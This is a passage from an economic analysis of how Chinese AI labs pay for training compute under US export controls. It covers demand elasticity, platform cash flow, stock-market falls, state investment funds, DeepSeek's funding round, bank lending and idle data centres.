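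**Fewer experiments.** A lab could protect its largest run by cutting other research. If Chinese labs did this, final runs should take a much larger share of their research compute than of OpenAI's. The share at Z.ai is 12.3%, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's is higher, but drops to about 12% without its video models. Labs that follow others also need fewer experiments, so even a high share would not prove that scarcity had forced the cuts. There is some evidence from inside the labs that experiments are limited. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author visited Moonshot, reports that researchers there were shocked at the idea that someone at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s to work with. Liang said that free-ranging research at DeepSeek uses very few chips. He also said that half of the core researchers spend their time labelling data because DeepSeek can't afford to buy enough of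 it, which is a response to the price of data rather than of compute.

Interconnects argues that Chinese labs can devote a larger share of their compute to training than American labs can, because their products reached a mass market later. That advantage is shrinking. Moonshot ran short of compute after releasing K3 and had to pause new subscriptions, genaiassembling reports. A company that turns away paying customers has usually run out of capacity, since otherwise it could rent more or at least raise its price.

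**Training abroad.** After K3's release, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs outside China. Labs went abroad mainly for large clusters of the best chips, which few Chinese owners could offer, rather than for lower prices. In April 2026, a B300 server cost slightly less to rent in China than in the United States. Because such clusters are scarce in China, the November 2026 rule could hurt even labs that are willing to pay more.

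**Delay.** The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. That implies a current interval of about six months, which must count upgrades such as K2.5 and K2.6, since K2 and K3 came a year apart. If Moonshot's training runs stay the same size and only their speed changes, the estimate implies that it would lose about half of its training compute.

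A delay doesn't change the number of FLOP in a run, so a comparison of K3 with its successor might show no effect. But with frontier runs growing fivefold a year, a run that finishes six months late is less than half as large, relative to the frontier, as it would have been on time. Moonshot's forecast is also evidence about demand. Moonshot is reportedly planning for a longer wait rather than higher spending, which suggests that it doesn't expect to be able to replace its foreign servers at a price it can pay.

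## How far can private money stretch?

If the price of compute rises, a lab can keep buying as much as before only if someone supplies the extra money. Apart from the state, that means customers, lenders and shareholders. Chinese AI firms raised record sums from them in the first eight months of 2026, but technology shares then fell sharply.

### What a financing limit does to elasticity

A firm with a fixed compute budget has a price elasticity of -1. Most firms can raise more money, but they have to pay a higher interest rate or give up a larger share of the company for the same sum.

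Let -ε (epsilon) be the firm's elasticity if it could raise any amount on the same terms. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which the cost of raising one more yuan increases when the firm spends 1% more. The firm buys compute until the last FLOP is worth its price multiplied by the cost of the last yuan raised. If a 1% price rise changes the firm's compute by e%, the value of the last FLOP changes by -e/ε percent and its full cost by 1 + φ(1 + e) percent. Setting these equal gives:

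e = -ε(1 + φ) ÷ (1 + εφ)

The table uses an ε of 0.4, the less elastic end of the long-run range from studies of similar demand.

| How fast funding gets dearer | Elasticity | Compute after a 50% price rise | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 (unlimited funds) | -0.4 | -15% | +28% |
| φ = 1 | -0.57 | -21% | +19% |
| φ = 5 | -0.8 | -28% | +8% |
| Fixed budget | -1 | -33% | none |

A financing limit moves the elasticity toward -1, whether it starts above or below that value. It makes demand more elastic here only because the firm's demand was inelastic to begin with. A firm whose elasticity would be -1.5 with unlimited funds wants to spend less when prices rise, so it has no use for extra money.

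The same firm can also respond differently to small and large price rises, which a study of small price changes would not show. Suppose a firm spends 100 million yuan on compute, has an ε of 0.4 and can spend at most 120 million. It can pay for all the compute it wants until prices have risen by about 36%. After that, its spending stays at 120 million, so the amount of compute it can buy is inversely proportional to the price.

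### Cash flow in China and the United States

The large platforms used to pay for AI with cash from their other businesses. In late 2025, China's big cloud providers spent about 50% of their operating cash flow on capex, compared with 71% for their American counterparts, according to UBS figures that Liu reports.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu no longer generate enough cash to cover their capex. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Their capex in that half-year was 208 billion yuan, so their operations must have brought in about 192 billion, and capex was roughly 108% of that. Tencent's 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments account for much of the deterioration. Without them, combined free cash flow would have been about plus 35 billion. If equipment prices rose by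 another 10% and the firms bought the same quantities, they would need up to 21 billion yuan more every six months.

American firms are in a similar position. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Channelwise reports that S&P Global Ratings expects all six hyperscalers it follows (the largest cloud companies) to have negative free cash flow this year and next, with no recovery until 2029.

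The two countries differ more in how firms fill the gap. The five American companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese firms rely on bank loans and share sales. They prefer loans to bonds because banks ask for less disclosure and like data centres as collateral, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium's findings. But some do sell bonds. Tencent and Baidu had sold yuan bonds worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) outside the mainland by September 2025, a record for the sector, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025).

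| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' free cash flow, 2025 | about $25 billion (three firms) | $191 billion (five firms) |
| Platforms' free cash flow, January–June 2026 | about -$2 billion | $14 billion |
| Interest on long-term debt | 2.6–2.8% | 4.4% |
| Annualised model revenue, 2026 | $10.7 billion (seven developers) | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| That revenue as a share of 2026 AI infrastructure spending | just under 8% | about 13% |
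| Lab's valuation divided by its annualised revenue | 46 to 163 | 21 to 34 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

Lower interest rates give Chinese firms one advantage. A Chinese firm that pays 1.5 million yuan for a server and borrows at 2.8% owes 42,000 yuan a year in interest. An American firm that buys the same server for the equivalent of 1 million yuan and borrows at 4.4% owes 44,000. The lower rate can offset the extra interest on a server that costs 50% more. But the Chinese firm still has to repay 50% more principal, and a server lasts only a few years.

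AI lab revenue covers only a small share of infrastructure spending in both China and the United States. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites Rhodium's finding that Chinese labs' revenue covers less than 8% of the country's infrastructure spending this year. By the same measure, OpenAI and Anthropic cover only about 13% of American spending. These percentages don't measure profitability, since much of the equipment serves advertising, shopping and cloud customers and will last beyond 2026. China's main disadvantage is that its firms can raise less outside money while they wait for revenue to grow.

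American firms have other ways to borrow. The six largest have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre leases, including some that have yet to start (Caixin Global, 2026). According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner stopped paying, which made the debt cheaper. But bond investors have become less eager. Huxiu cites a count in which their orders fell from nearly $5 for every dollar of bonds on offer in February to less than $2 in July. Cytera (2026) argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's approach may hold up better in a downturn.

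### The fall in technology shares

The STAR 50, an index of large technology companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, fell by about 40% between its June peak and the end of October, wiping out some $480 billion, according to Chang's *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%* (2026). By 20 November it was 43% below its late-July level, according to New York Times figures that Stan cites.

But the index had risen by about 75% between April and June, to more than 80 times analysts' profit forecasts, according to ChinaTechNews.com in *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). The 40% fall therefore left it about 5% above where the rally began. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan in January–March, before that rally, which was 185% more than a year earlier, according to Lee (2026) in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private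 capital investment*. So investors were willing to back AI companies when share prices were roughly where they are today, although at that point they had not just lost money on them.

ByteDance is the least exposed to the fall. It publishes no accounts, but Huxiu cites an estimate that Douyin, its Chinese video app, takes in more than 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. That is more than 365 billion yuan a year before costs, well above the roughly 200 billion that ByteDance planned in May to spend on AI. Its AI chatbot, Doubao, brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, so advertising is paying for the compute.

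Banks are also eager to lend to ByteDance. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company asked for $20 billion, received more than $30 billion in orders and took $29.6 billion. A firm near its financing limit pays more as it borrows more, but ByteDance got a larger loan at a lower cost. This suggests a φ close to zero, and the extra $9.6 billion would nearly cover a 50% price rise on $20 billion of equipment. But the loan predates most of the news about falling shares, and banks may be less generous next time.

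Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are more exposed, through their customers as well as their shares. In 2025, 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue came from shopping, entertainment and advertising, which depend on household consumption, and consumption in China is weak. A price war with JD.com and Meituan helped cut the profits of Alibaba's shopping business by 44% in its last financial year. Lee reports that Alibaba's total net profit fell by 75% in April–June 2026 while its capex rose by 75%. Baidu earned 2.3 billion yuan that quarter and spent 11.4 billion on capex. Tencent is doing better, with advertising revenue up 22%, which it credits partly to AI.

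In August Alibaba sought $10.2 billion from shareholders, about as much as its capex in the previous quarter. IANS's *China stocks enter bear market as AI enthusiasm fades, growth concerns mount* (2026) reports that shares have also fallen in Hong Kong, where the Chinese platforms trade. If Alibaba's share price fell by 30%, the company would have to issue 43% more shares to raise the same sum. It could borrow instead. Moody's, cited by Caixin Global, says that the platforms hold more cash than debt and may sell more bonds. The fall in share prices makes funding more expensive for them but doesn't cut it off, so φ is above zero but probably still low. Weak consumption is the bigger problem, because it reduces the cash they could use to pay higher prices for compute.

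### The labs that live on new funding

Independent labs have no large advertising business and little collateral for bank loans, since most of their value is in their researchers. Yap (2026) argues in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that these labs will have to turn to stock-market listings and private credit.

Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, through private rounds, listings and further share sales. In August, investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion, up from $4 billion at the end of 2025. Export controls can't explain the twentyfold increase in funding, because compute prices rose by far less. Investors were mostly betting on better models and rising share prices.

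Once a lab has raised the money, though, the premium determines how much compute it buys. The four labs' 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) would buy five clusters of 50,000 B300s each at the American price, but only three at April's grey-market price. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its November stock-market listing, about three times what the four Chinese labs had raised in eight months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026).

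Revenue could eventually loosen the limit. Z.ai's annualised revenue grew from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 26% in the first half of the year. At that margin, August's annualised revenue would leave about $420 million a year for research, staff and other costs, roughly twice what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. Labs also earn more abroad. Moonshot gets over half its revenue from foreign users and is negotiating for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on K3.

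These margins depend heavily on the price of compute. If compute were the whole direct cost of serving customers, a 35% price rise would wipe out Z.ai's gross profit, and a 22% rise would wipe out MiniMax's. DeepSeek's margin was about 45% in July, so wiping out its gross profit would take an 82% rise. A lab can pass some of the increase on to its customers, as Z.ai has done, but a lower margin makes the company less attractive to investors just as it needs more money from them. The price rise therefore also shrinks the lab's budget. If every 1% rise in the price of compute reduced the money a lab could raise by 0.2%, the elasticity of its demand for compute would be -1.2, and a 50% price rise would cut the compute it buys by 39%.

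Falling valuations make it even harder for labs to fund more expensive compute with private money. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion needs $5 billion for compute and raises it by selling new investors 10% of the company. If its value halves and compute prices rise 50%, it needs $7.5 billion for the same compute and has to sell 30%. Its founders may well buy less compute instead.

Some investors can also ask for their money back. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause. This obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a deadline for listing. If falling share prices delay a listing, a lab with such a clause might have to pay the investor with cash it had set aside for compute. It isn't known whether the leading labs have agreed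 to such terms.

The best-known labs could still raise money in the autumn. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing in October, after most of the fall in shares. CNBC's sources said the round might double to $15 billion. DeepSeek's earlier round was $7.4 billion, so the new total may include money it already had. DeepSeek is also preparing to list on the STAR Market, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The fall in shares directly affects that plan. Smaller labs, without Tencent behind them, are likely to find it harder to raise money.

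Labs that rent compute also depend on the credit of the companies they rent from. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in China involved finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. Huxiu reports that a Sichuan company that had used such leases to buy chips went bankrupt, and that 15 leasing companies lost money. Lending against the premium over American prices is also risky. At April's prices, a server used as collateral could lose nearly half its value overnight if Washington relaxed the controls. A cautious lender would finance only the server's American price, and the buyer would have to cover the premium itself.

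### Is money or hardware the tighter limit?

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in ChinaTalk that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI companies.

Wright's evidence is about large buyers of compute. Rhodium compared the investment plans of the platforms, telecom companies, data-centre operators and labs with their cash flow and revenue, and found that revenue falls far short of the plans. Wang interviewed venture capitalists and people at start-ups, and studied how state-backed funds draw private money into favoured industries. She argues that American limits on investment in China will not change much, because Chinese money has replaced most of the foreign money. The share of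 Chinese venture fundraising that went to funds that raise dollars fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

The sums in Wang's examples are too small for frontier training. Chinese start-ups that build robots and other physical AI raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds in the first nine months of 2025. The average round was 82 million yuan, enough for about 12 B300 servers at April's grey-market price. A cluster of 50,000 chips needs 6,250 servers. Even if a country has plenty of money for hundreds of start-ups, it may have no lab that can afford such a cluster.

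Wang and Wright overlap on the labs. Wang includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax among the companies now looking for customers abroad, but she also writes that many model developers have accepted lower valuations or closed, which fits Wright's view of individual firms. Wang expects the industry to thrive anyway, as the electric vehicle industry did after about 400 of 500 Chinese start-ups had closed. She may be right about the spread of AI through the economy, but the size of the largest training run depends on what a single buyer can pay, and Wright's evidence is more relevant to that question.

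Money and hardware can also limit compute purchases at different times. In mid-2026 hardware was probably the tighter limit for both DeepSeek, which was struggling to spend what it had raised, and Tencent, which was paying in advance for its place in the queue. If money had been the tighter limit, suppliers would have had unsold chips. As Chinese factories produce more chips, labs will be able to spend their money faster, and more of them will run out. A lab's compute budget could then look much more sensitive to price than it did during the shortage, even if the lab's ambitions hadn't changed.

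Frontier labs may not be able to rely on bank loans, because banks have been shifting their lending from private companies to state-owned ones, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026). State investment could make up for this, but Rhodium expects it to keep going mainly to chipmakers, which would leave the labs dependent on the stock market.

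## How much of the extra cost do state funds carry?

State funds have paid very little towards China's frontier training runs. Most of their money goes to chip factories. That spending may make compute cheaper in later years, but it does not increase labs' budgets now.

### Where the money goes

The largest programme is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry and China Development Bank, a state bank that lends for government priorities, supplied most of its money when it began in 2014, according to Wang. Its three phases total 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the size of the national AI fund.

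| Programme | Size (billion yuan) | Purpose | Known recipients or operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase (2014) | 138.7 | Chip supply chain | SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, equipment makers |
| Big Fund, second phase (2019) | 204 | Weak points in that chain | Largely chip manufacturing |
| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | 344 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Chip industry |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (January 2025) | 60 | Young AI companies, from compute and data to robots | DeepSeek (1 billion) |
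| National venture capital guidance fund (late 2025) | 100 | Young technology companies, through regional funds | Over 25 deals in chips, quantum computing, drugs and AI |
| National data-centre plan (draft, June 2026) | about 2,000 over five years | A network of AI data centres | China Mobile and China Telecom |

*China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, finds that the state reserves its heaviest support for chips and gives AI models much less direct help. The Big Fund's record is mixed. SMIC and YMTC now dominate Chinese chipmaking, but Tsinghua Unigroup, another high-profile chipmaker, collapsed. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips even if it becomes more aggressive.

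The Chinese government launched the AI fund days after the US tightened its chip controls in January 2025, so the fund may be partly a response to them. But its size is fixed in yuan, so unless the government adds money when compute gets more expensive, the fund's demand for compute has a price elasticity of -1, like that of any fixed budget.

All these sizes are targets or promises, and government guidance funds often raise less than they aim for. According to Wang, 2,023 of these funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 and commitments of 6.44 trillion, or 62% of the target. Investors may not have paid in all of that, and paid-in totals for the individual national funds are hard to find. A local fund in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has invested 1.085 billion of its 2 billion yuan, mainly in power and computing infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).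 If the national AI fund had invested the same share, it would have spent about 33 billion yuan.

### Who paid for DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, is the clearest test of whether Beijing will pay for a frontier lab. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) lists these contributions:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
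|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 |
| Investors not named | at least 5 |

The state fund's 1 billion yuan (about $148 million) was therefore 2% of the round. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) gives the same amounts, but it isn't independent confirmation because the investor breakdown comes from The Information. The Information's report, *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the deal. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) used separate sources and confirms the total and Liang's share, but not the state fund's.

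More state money may have come in indirectly. State-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money Chinese venture funds raised in 2024, according to Wang, so a private fund's stake can be largely public money. The unnamed investors might also include state bodies. In May, Gu, Guan and colleagues reported in *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* that the national social security fund and Hangzhou's state investors were among the potential backers. If every unnamed investor were a state body and 82% of IDG's money were public, the state's share would still be only about a sixth.

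The state could have played a much larger part. Gu and colleagues reported that the Big Fund's third phase was likely to lead the round, but Liang led it. Chelsea_Sun (2026) calls the state's entry "murky" in *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round*. The AI fund's registration lists the Big Fund's third phase as a partner, which may explain some of the confusion. It also means that some of the same money is counted in the sizes of both funds.

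Liang may not have wanted more state money. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, which gave them no votes in DeepSeek and barred them from selling for five years. Only the state fund invested directly, with voting rights and the freedom to sell earlier. The fund's stake is about 0.3% of the company at a valuation of 351 billion yuan, which Sacra takes from a July filing. The terms suggest that Beijing wanted a say in DeepSeek more than it wanted to finance the company's computing.

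One billion yuan would rent enough compute to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro about seven times, at the earlier estimate of $21 million per run. But it would buy only 143 B300 servers at April's grey-market price, and a 50,000-chip cluster needs 6,250 servers. If DeepSeek spent the whole funding round on compute at a 50% premium, the premium would total about 17 billion yuan, and the state's one billion yuan would cover 6% of it.

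Even 6% probably overstates the state's effect on DeepSeek's budget. Investor demand raised the company's valuation from around $10 billion in April to more than $50 billion in June, so other investors would probably have supplied the missing billion. Sacra also cites a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October. Unless state funds put in more then, their known contribution is below 1% of everything DeepSeek has raised from investors.

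### Z.ai and Moonshot

State money has mattered more to Z.ai. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Hangzhou state investors had joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan, and that state investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu had followed with 500 million and 300 million. Together the three deals raised about $250 million, slightly more than Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. Some of the Hangzhou money may have come from private investors, and Z.ai also had to pay staff. Still, local governments can evidently keep a lab of that size training when its revenue would not cover the cost.

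These deals brought in far less than a frontier cluster costs, and they came before Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026. Since then, the company has raised much more from the stock market.

Moonshot has relied mainly on Alibaba, Tencent and private venture funds. Gu and colleagues identify no state fund in their account of its spring 2026 rounds, though public money could have reached both Moonshot and DeepSeek through private funds. StepFun, a smaller lab, was expecting money from Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which the Hong Kong government owns, as part of a round of nearly $2.5 billion.

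### How much of 2026 spending could equity cover?

Rhodium estimates AI infrastructure spending in 2026 at 932 billion yuan. In the last column below, we assume that all of this spending carries a 50% premium, so a third of it, or 311 billion yuan, would be extra cost.

| State equity that reaches labs in 2026 | Billion yuan | Share of spending | Share of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the known DeepSeek stake | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
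| A fifth of the AI fund | 12 | 1.3% | 4% |
| The whole AI fund | 60 | 6% | 19% |
| The whole AI fund and the whole venture fund | 160 | 17% | 52% |

The true figure is probably between the first two rows. A fund that invests steadily over five years would spend a fifth of its money in 2026, but the AI fund also has to back robot makers, data companies and self-driving cars. State equity therefore probably covers less than 1% of the year's spending. Local funds such as Shenzhen's could add to this. China Banking News reports that the city has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, which would provide another 2 billion yuan a year if the city spent it evenly over five years.

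Buildings and ordinary servers don't carry this premium, so the extra cost is smaller than 311 billion yuan and state money covers a larger share of it. If the premium averaged 20%, the extra cost would be 155 billion yuan, and a fifth of the AI fund would cover 8% of it.

Most of the 932 billion yuan comes from platforms and telecom companies. For the independent labs, a better comparison is the 179 billion yuan that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised in the first eight months of 2026. A fifth of the AI fund equals 7% of that 179 billion.

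Beijing has so far chosen to spread its money, but it could have a much larger effect on the biggest training run by backing one lab. The state can clearly afford a frontier run. The servers for a cluster of 50,000 B300s cost about 44 billion yuan at April's grey-market price. Networking and energy bring the total to about 53 billion, so the AI fund could buy one such cluster by spending nearly all its money.

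### How chip money lowers the price later

State funding for chip factories can increase the supply of compute, which lowers the price for everyone. Equity in a lab lets the lab buy more compute at today's price, but during a shortage it may only push that price up.

Suppose state-funded factories let chipmakers supply 20% more compute at every price. Suppose demand has a price elasticity of -0.5, and a 1% price increase raises supply by 0.2%. The price then has to fall by about 23% for buyers to take the extra output. They get 14% more compute and spend 12% less on it. In this example, the state reduces the cost premium itself, so labs have less to absorb.

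State funding for chipmakers takes years to benefit AI labs, because companies have to build a factory, equip it and learn to run it. The benefit also depends on whether the money increases output. While chips are scarce, their price depends on what buyers will pay, so a subsidy that only lowers SMIC's costs becomes profit for SMIC or its customers, and labs pay as much as before. MERICS reported in 2025 that Huawei had access to as much as 70% of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, its most advanced, while China's other chip designers competed for the rest. With so little competition, Huawei may be slow to pass on savings.

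Memory could limit AI chip production even if SMIC expands. According to a Bloomberg Intelligence survey reported by Gao, the bottleneck is moving from processors to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The shortage has been very profitable for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of working memory. Gu and colleagues report that it made a profit of 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Chinese buyers who overpay for memory are therefore helping to finance the next Chinese factories, in addition to whatever the Big Fund contributes.

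At first, cheaper Chinese chips will mainly help with serving users, though this also frees Nvidia chips for training.

### The 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan

The data-centre plan is large enough to change how much of the extra cost state funds carry, but it was still a draft in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, cites a Bloomberg report that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wants to link the country's scattered computing facilities into one network by 2028. State telecom companies would run most of the network, and government borrowing would provide some of the money. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips.

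Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, or 43% of Rhodium's total for 2026. The two figures can't be added because Rhodium's total already includes the telecom companies' spending.

In July, an NDRC spokesperson said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The firms in Rhodium's survey already plan to spend more than 2.1 trillion yuan in 2026 and 2027, and they would pass 4 trillion in 2029 if they kept spending at the 2027 rate. The two totals may cover different things, but the official forecast doesn't require the state to add to what firms already intend to spend.

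The network may also be poorly suited to frontier training. Gao describes its purpose as spreading AI through fields such as healthcare and city management. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so many distant centres can't easily replace one large cluster. Each centre can, however, handle users' questions separately.

The rule on Chinese technology reduces how much compute the money buys. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's newest chips cost 2.25 times as much as B300s for the same peak speed. If the telecom companies spend 80% of their chip budget on Huawei and the rest on B300s at American prices, they get 44% less compute than if they spent it all on B300s. RAND describes a wider shift in Chinese industrial policy from direct spending towards mandates, which spread the cost across firms. The 80% rule fits that description, because the government creates demand for Huawei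 and the data centres' users bear part of the burden through higher rents or slower chips.

Still, 5% of one year's spending under the plan would be 20 billion yuan, as much as Liang hoped DeepSeek would spend in a year. If the telecom companies spent that money on one large cluster and rented it to a lab below cost, they could pay for a good part of a frontier training run.

### What a state bank loan is worth

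State banks lend far more than the AI funds invest. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms stood at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21% from a year earlier, according to China Banking News. Banks have already paid out this money, while the funds have yet to pay out much of what they promised.

But a loan covers a higher price only until the borrower has to repay it, so the lasting subsidy is the interest saved. If a lab borrows 1 billion yuan at one percentage point below the rate it would otherwise pay, it saves 10 million yuan a year, enough for one or two grey-market servers. Across all 3.27 trillion yuan of loans, the same discount would be worth 33 billion yuan a year, spread over a large number of firms, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

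Banks are also unlikely to favour labs. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) found that banks concentrated their lending on the largest borrowers, because low interest rates had reduced the banks' profits and they could not afford many bad loans. This helps telecom companies and large platforms more than labs.

### Idle servers during a shortage

Local governments have paid for a lot of computing capacity that few people use. Wang reports that after more than 500 data-centre projects were proposed in 2023 and 2024, many centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers scrapped more than 100 projects. A centre running at 25% of capacity has three times the fixed cost per useful FLOP of the same centre running at 75%.

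In November 2026 the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, criticised local authorities for acquiring land and buying chips without finding out what customers needed. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* summarises the article. Companies tied to local governments had filled some centres with weak or mid-range chips that can't handle large language models. Weak chips could therefore be in surplus while advanced ones remained scarce. *Banyuetan*, a magazine that the state news agency Xinhua publishes for the party, had made the same complaint in June.

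The *Study Times* reported that 71.4% of the country's data-centre racks were occupied at the end of June. This is consistent with the reports of idle chips, because a rack full of unused servers counts as occupied. If the chips in occupied racks worked 30% of the time, about 21% of total capacity would be in use.

Idle centres also distort the spending figures. When a local government buys unsuitable chips at a high price, the purchase adds to China's AI spending and may make the government look like a buyer that doesn't care about price, but it provides no compute for a frontier run.

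*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Dongguan, a city in Guangdong, plans a 100 billion yuan computing park in the small town of Shatian, which is as much as the national venture fund and well above the whole AI fund. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre with 15,000 petaFLOP/s. If its chips could work as one cluster at 25% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, more than the higher estimate for Kimi K3. This figure depends heavily on which number format the centre's speed refers to and whether the chips stay synchronised. Even so, the comparison shows how much compute China could put into one training run if fewer places built their own centres.

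Beijing has tried to limit the duplication. The NDRC has tightened approvals for new data centres, and Xi Jinping warned in October against the disorderly expansion of technology industries. Fewer wasteful projects would leave more chips for firms with customers. Stricter oversight could also make local officials more reluctant to back an expensive training run that might fail.

### How patient is state capital?

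Training a frontier model takes money that investors may not recover for years. Government guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that the people who make the decisions often want results within three to five years. Local officials change posts about that often and need results to show before they leave. These officials may also require a company to bring business to their area, so a lab might have to open an office or rent a local data centre to get the money.

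According to Rhodium's 2024 study, officials tend to treat an investment like a loan because a loss can look like a waste of public assets or even corruption. Like private investors, they often insist on a redemption clause, which lets them demand their money back. Wang reports that in about two-thirds of the Chinese deals with such clauses, the founder is personally liable. Under guidance from China's highest court, investors must now use this right within six months after it is triggered, which discourages them from waiting for a troubled company to recover.

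Suppose a lab takes 1 billion yuan from a fund that can demand its money back after four years, with 8% interest compounded annually, if the lab misses its target. The lab would then owe 1.36 billion yuan. This clause hardens the lab's budget constraint because the fund withdraws money when the lab is in trouble, whereas a firm with a soft budget constraint would expect to receive more money.

In July 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* ran three commentaries in a row calling for more patient investment in technology (Ma, 2026, *Chinese political journal calls for 'patient capital' amid AI investment frenzy*). DeepSeek secured such investment mainly by restricting when private investors can sell. In its June round, only the state fund may sell its stake within five years.

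### Do state-backed firms grow?

Government venture capital has a better record than the idle data centres suggest. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a 2024 study by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They traced money from 1,863 government funds through thousands of intermediate funds to companies, and compared these investments with private ones. Government funds tended to choose AI firms that had produced less software than those private investors chose. By 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software output by 500%, growing faster than privately backed firms.

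The funded firms were still producing less in total, and fast growth is easier from a low base. Going from 2 programs to 12 is 500% growth, while going from 20 to 60 is only 200% but adds four times as many programs. Officials may also have picked firms they knew would soon win local contracts. The study therefore doesn't prove that the money caused the growth or show whether the results were worth the cost.

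Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government money first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a government investment as a sign that an unfamiliar firm is promising. The national venture fund relies on this effect. The government hopes the fund's 100 billion yuan will draw in about a trillion yuan from regional and private investors.

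State money could do little to attract private investors to a famous lab like DeepSeek, because they were already competing to fund it. Government venture capital probably matters most to little-known young firms, but it is spread thinly among them. About $210 billion went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, an average of $150,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $150,000 pays for less than 1% of a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

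## What do compute vouchers and cheap electricity change?

A compute voucher repays part of what a user spends on renting computing power, so unlike an equity stake, it lowers the price the user pays. But cities give vouchers mostly to small users, in amounts far below the cost of a frontier training run. Much larger buyers get cheap electricity, but electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of compute.

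### From application to repayment

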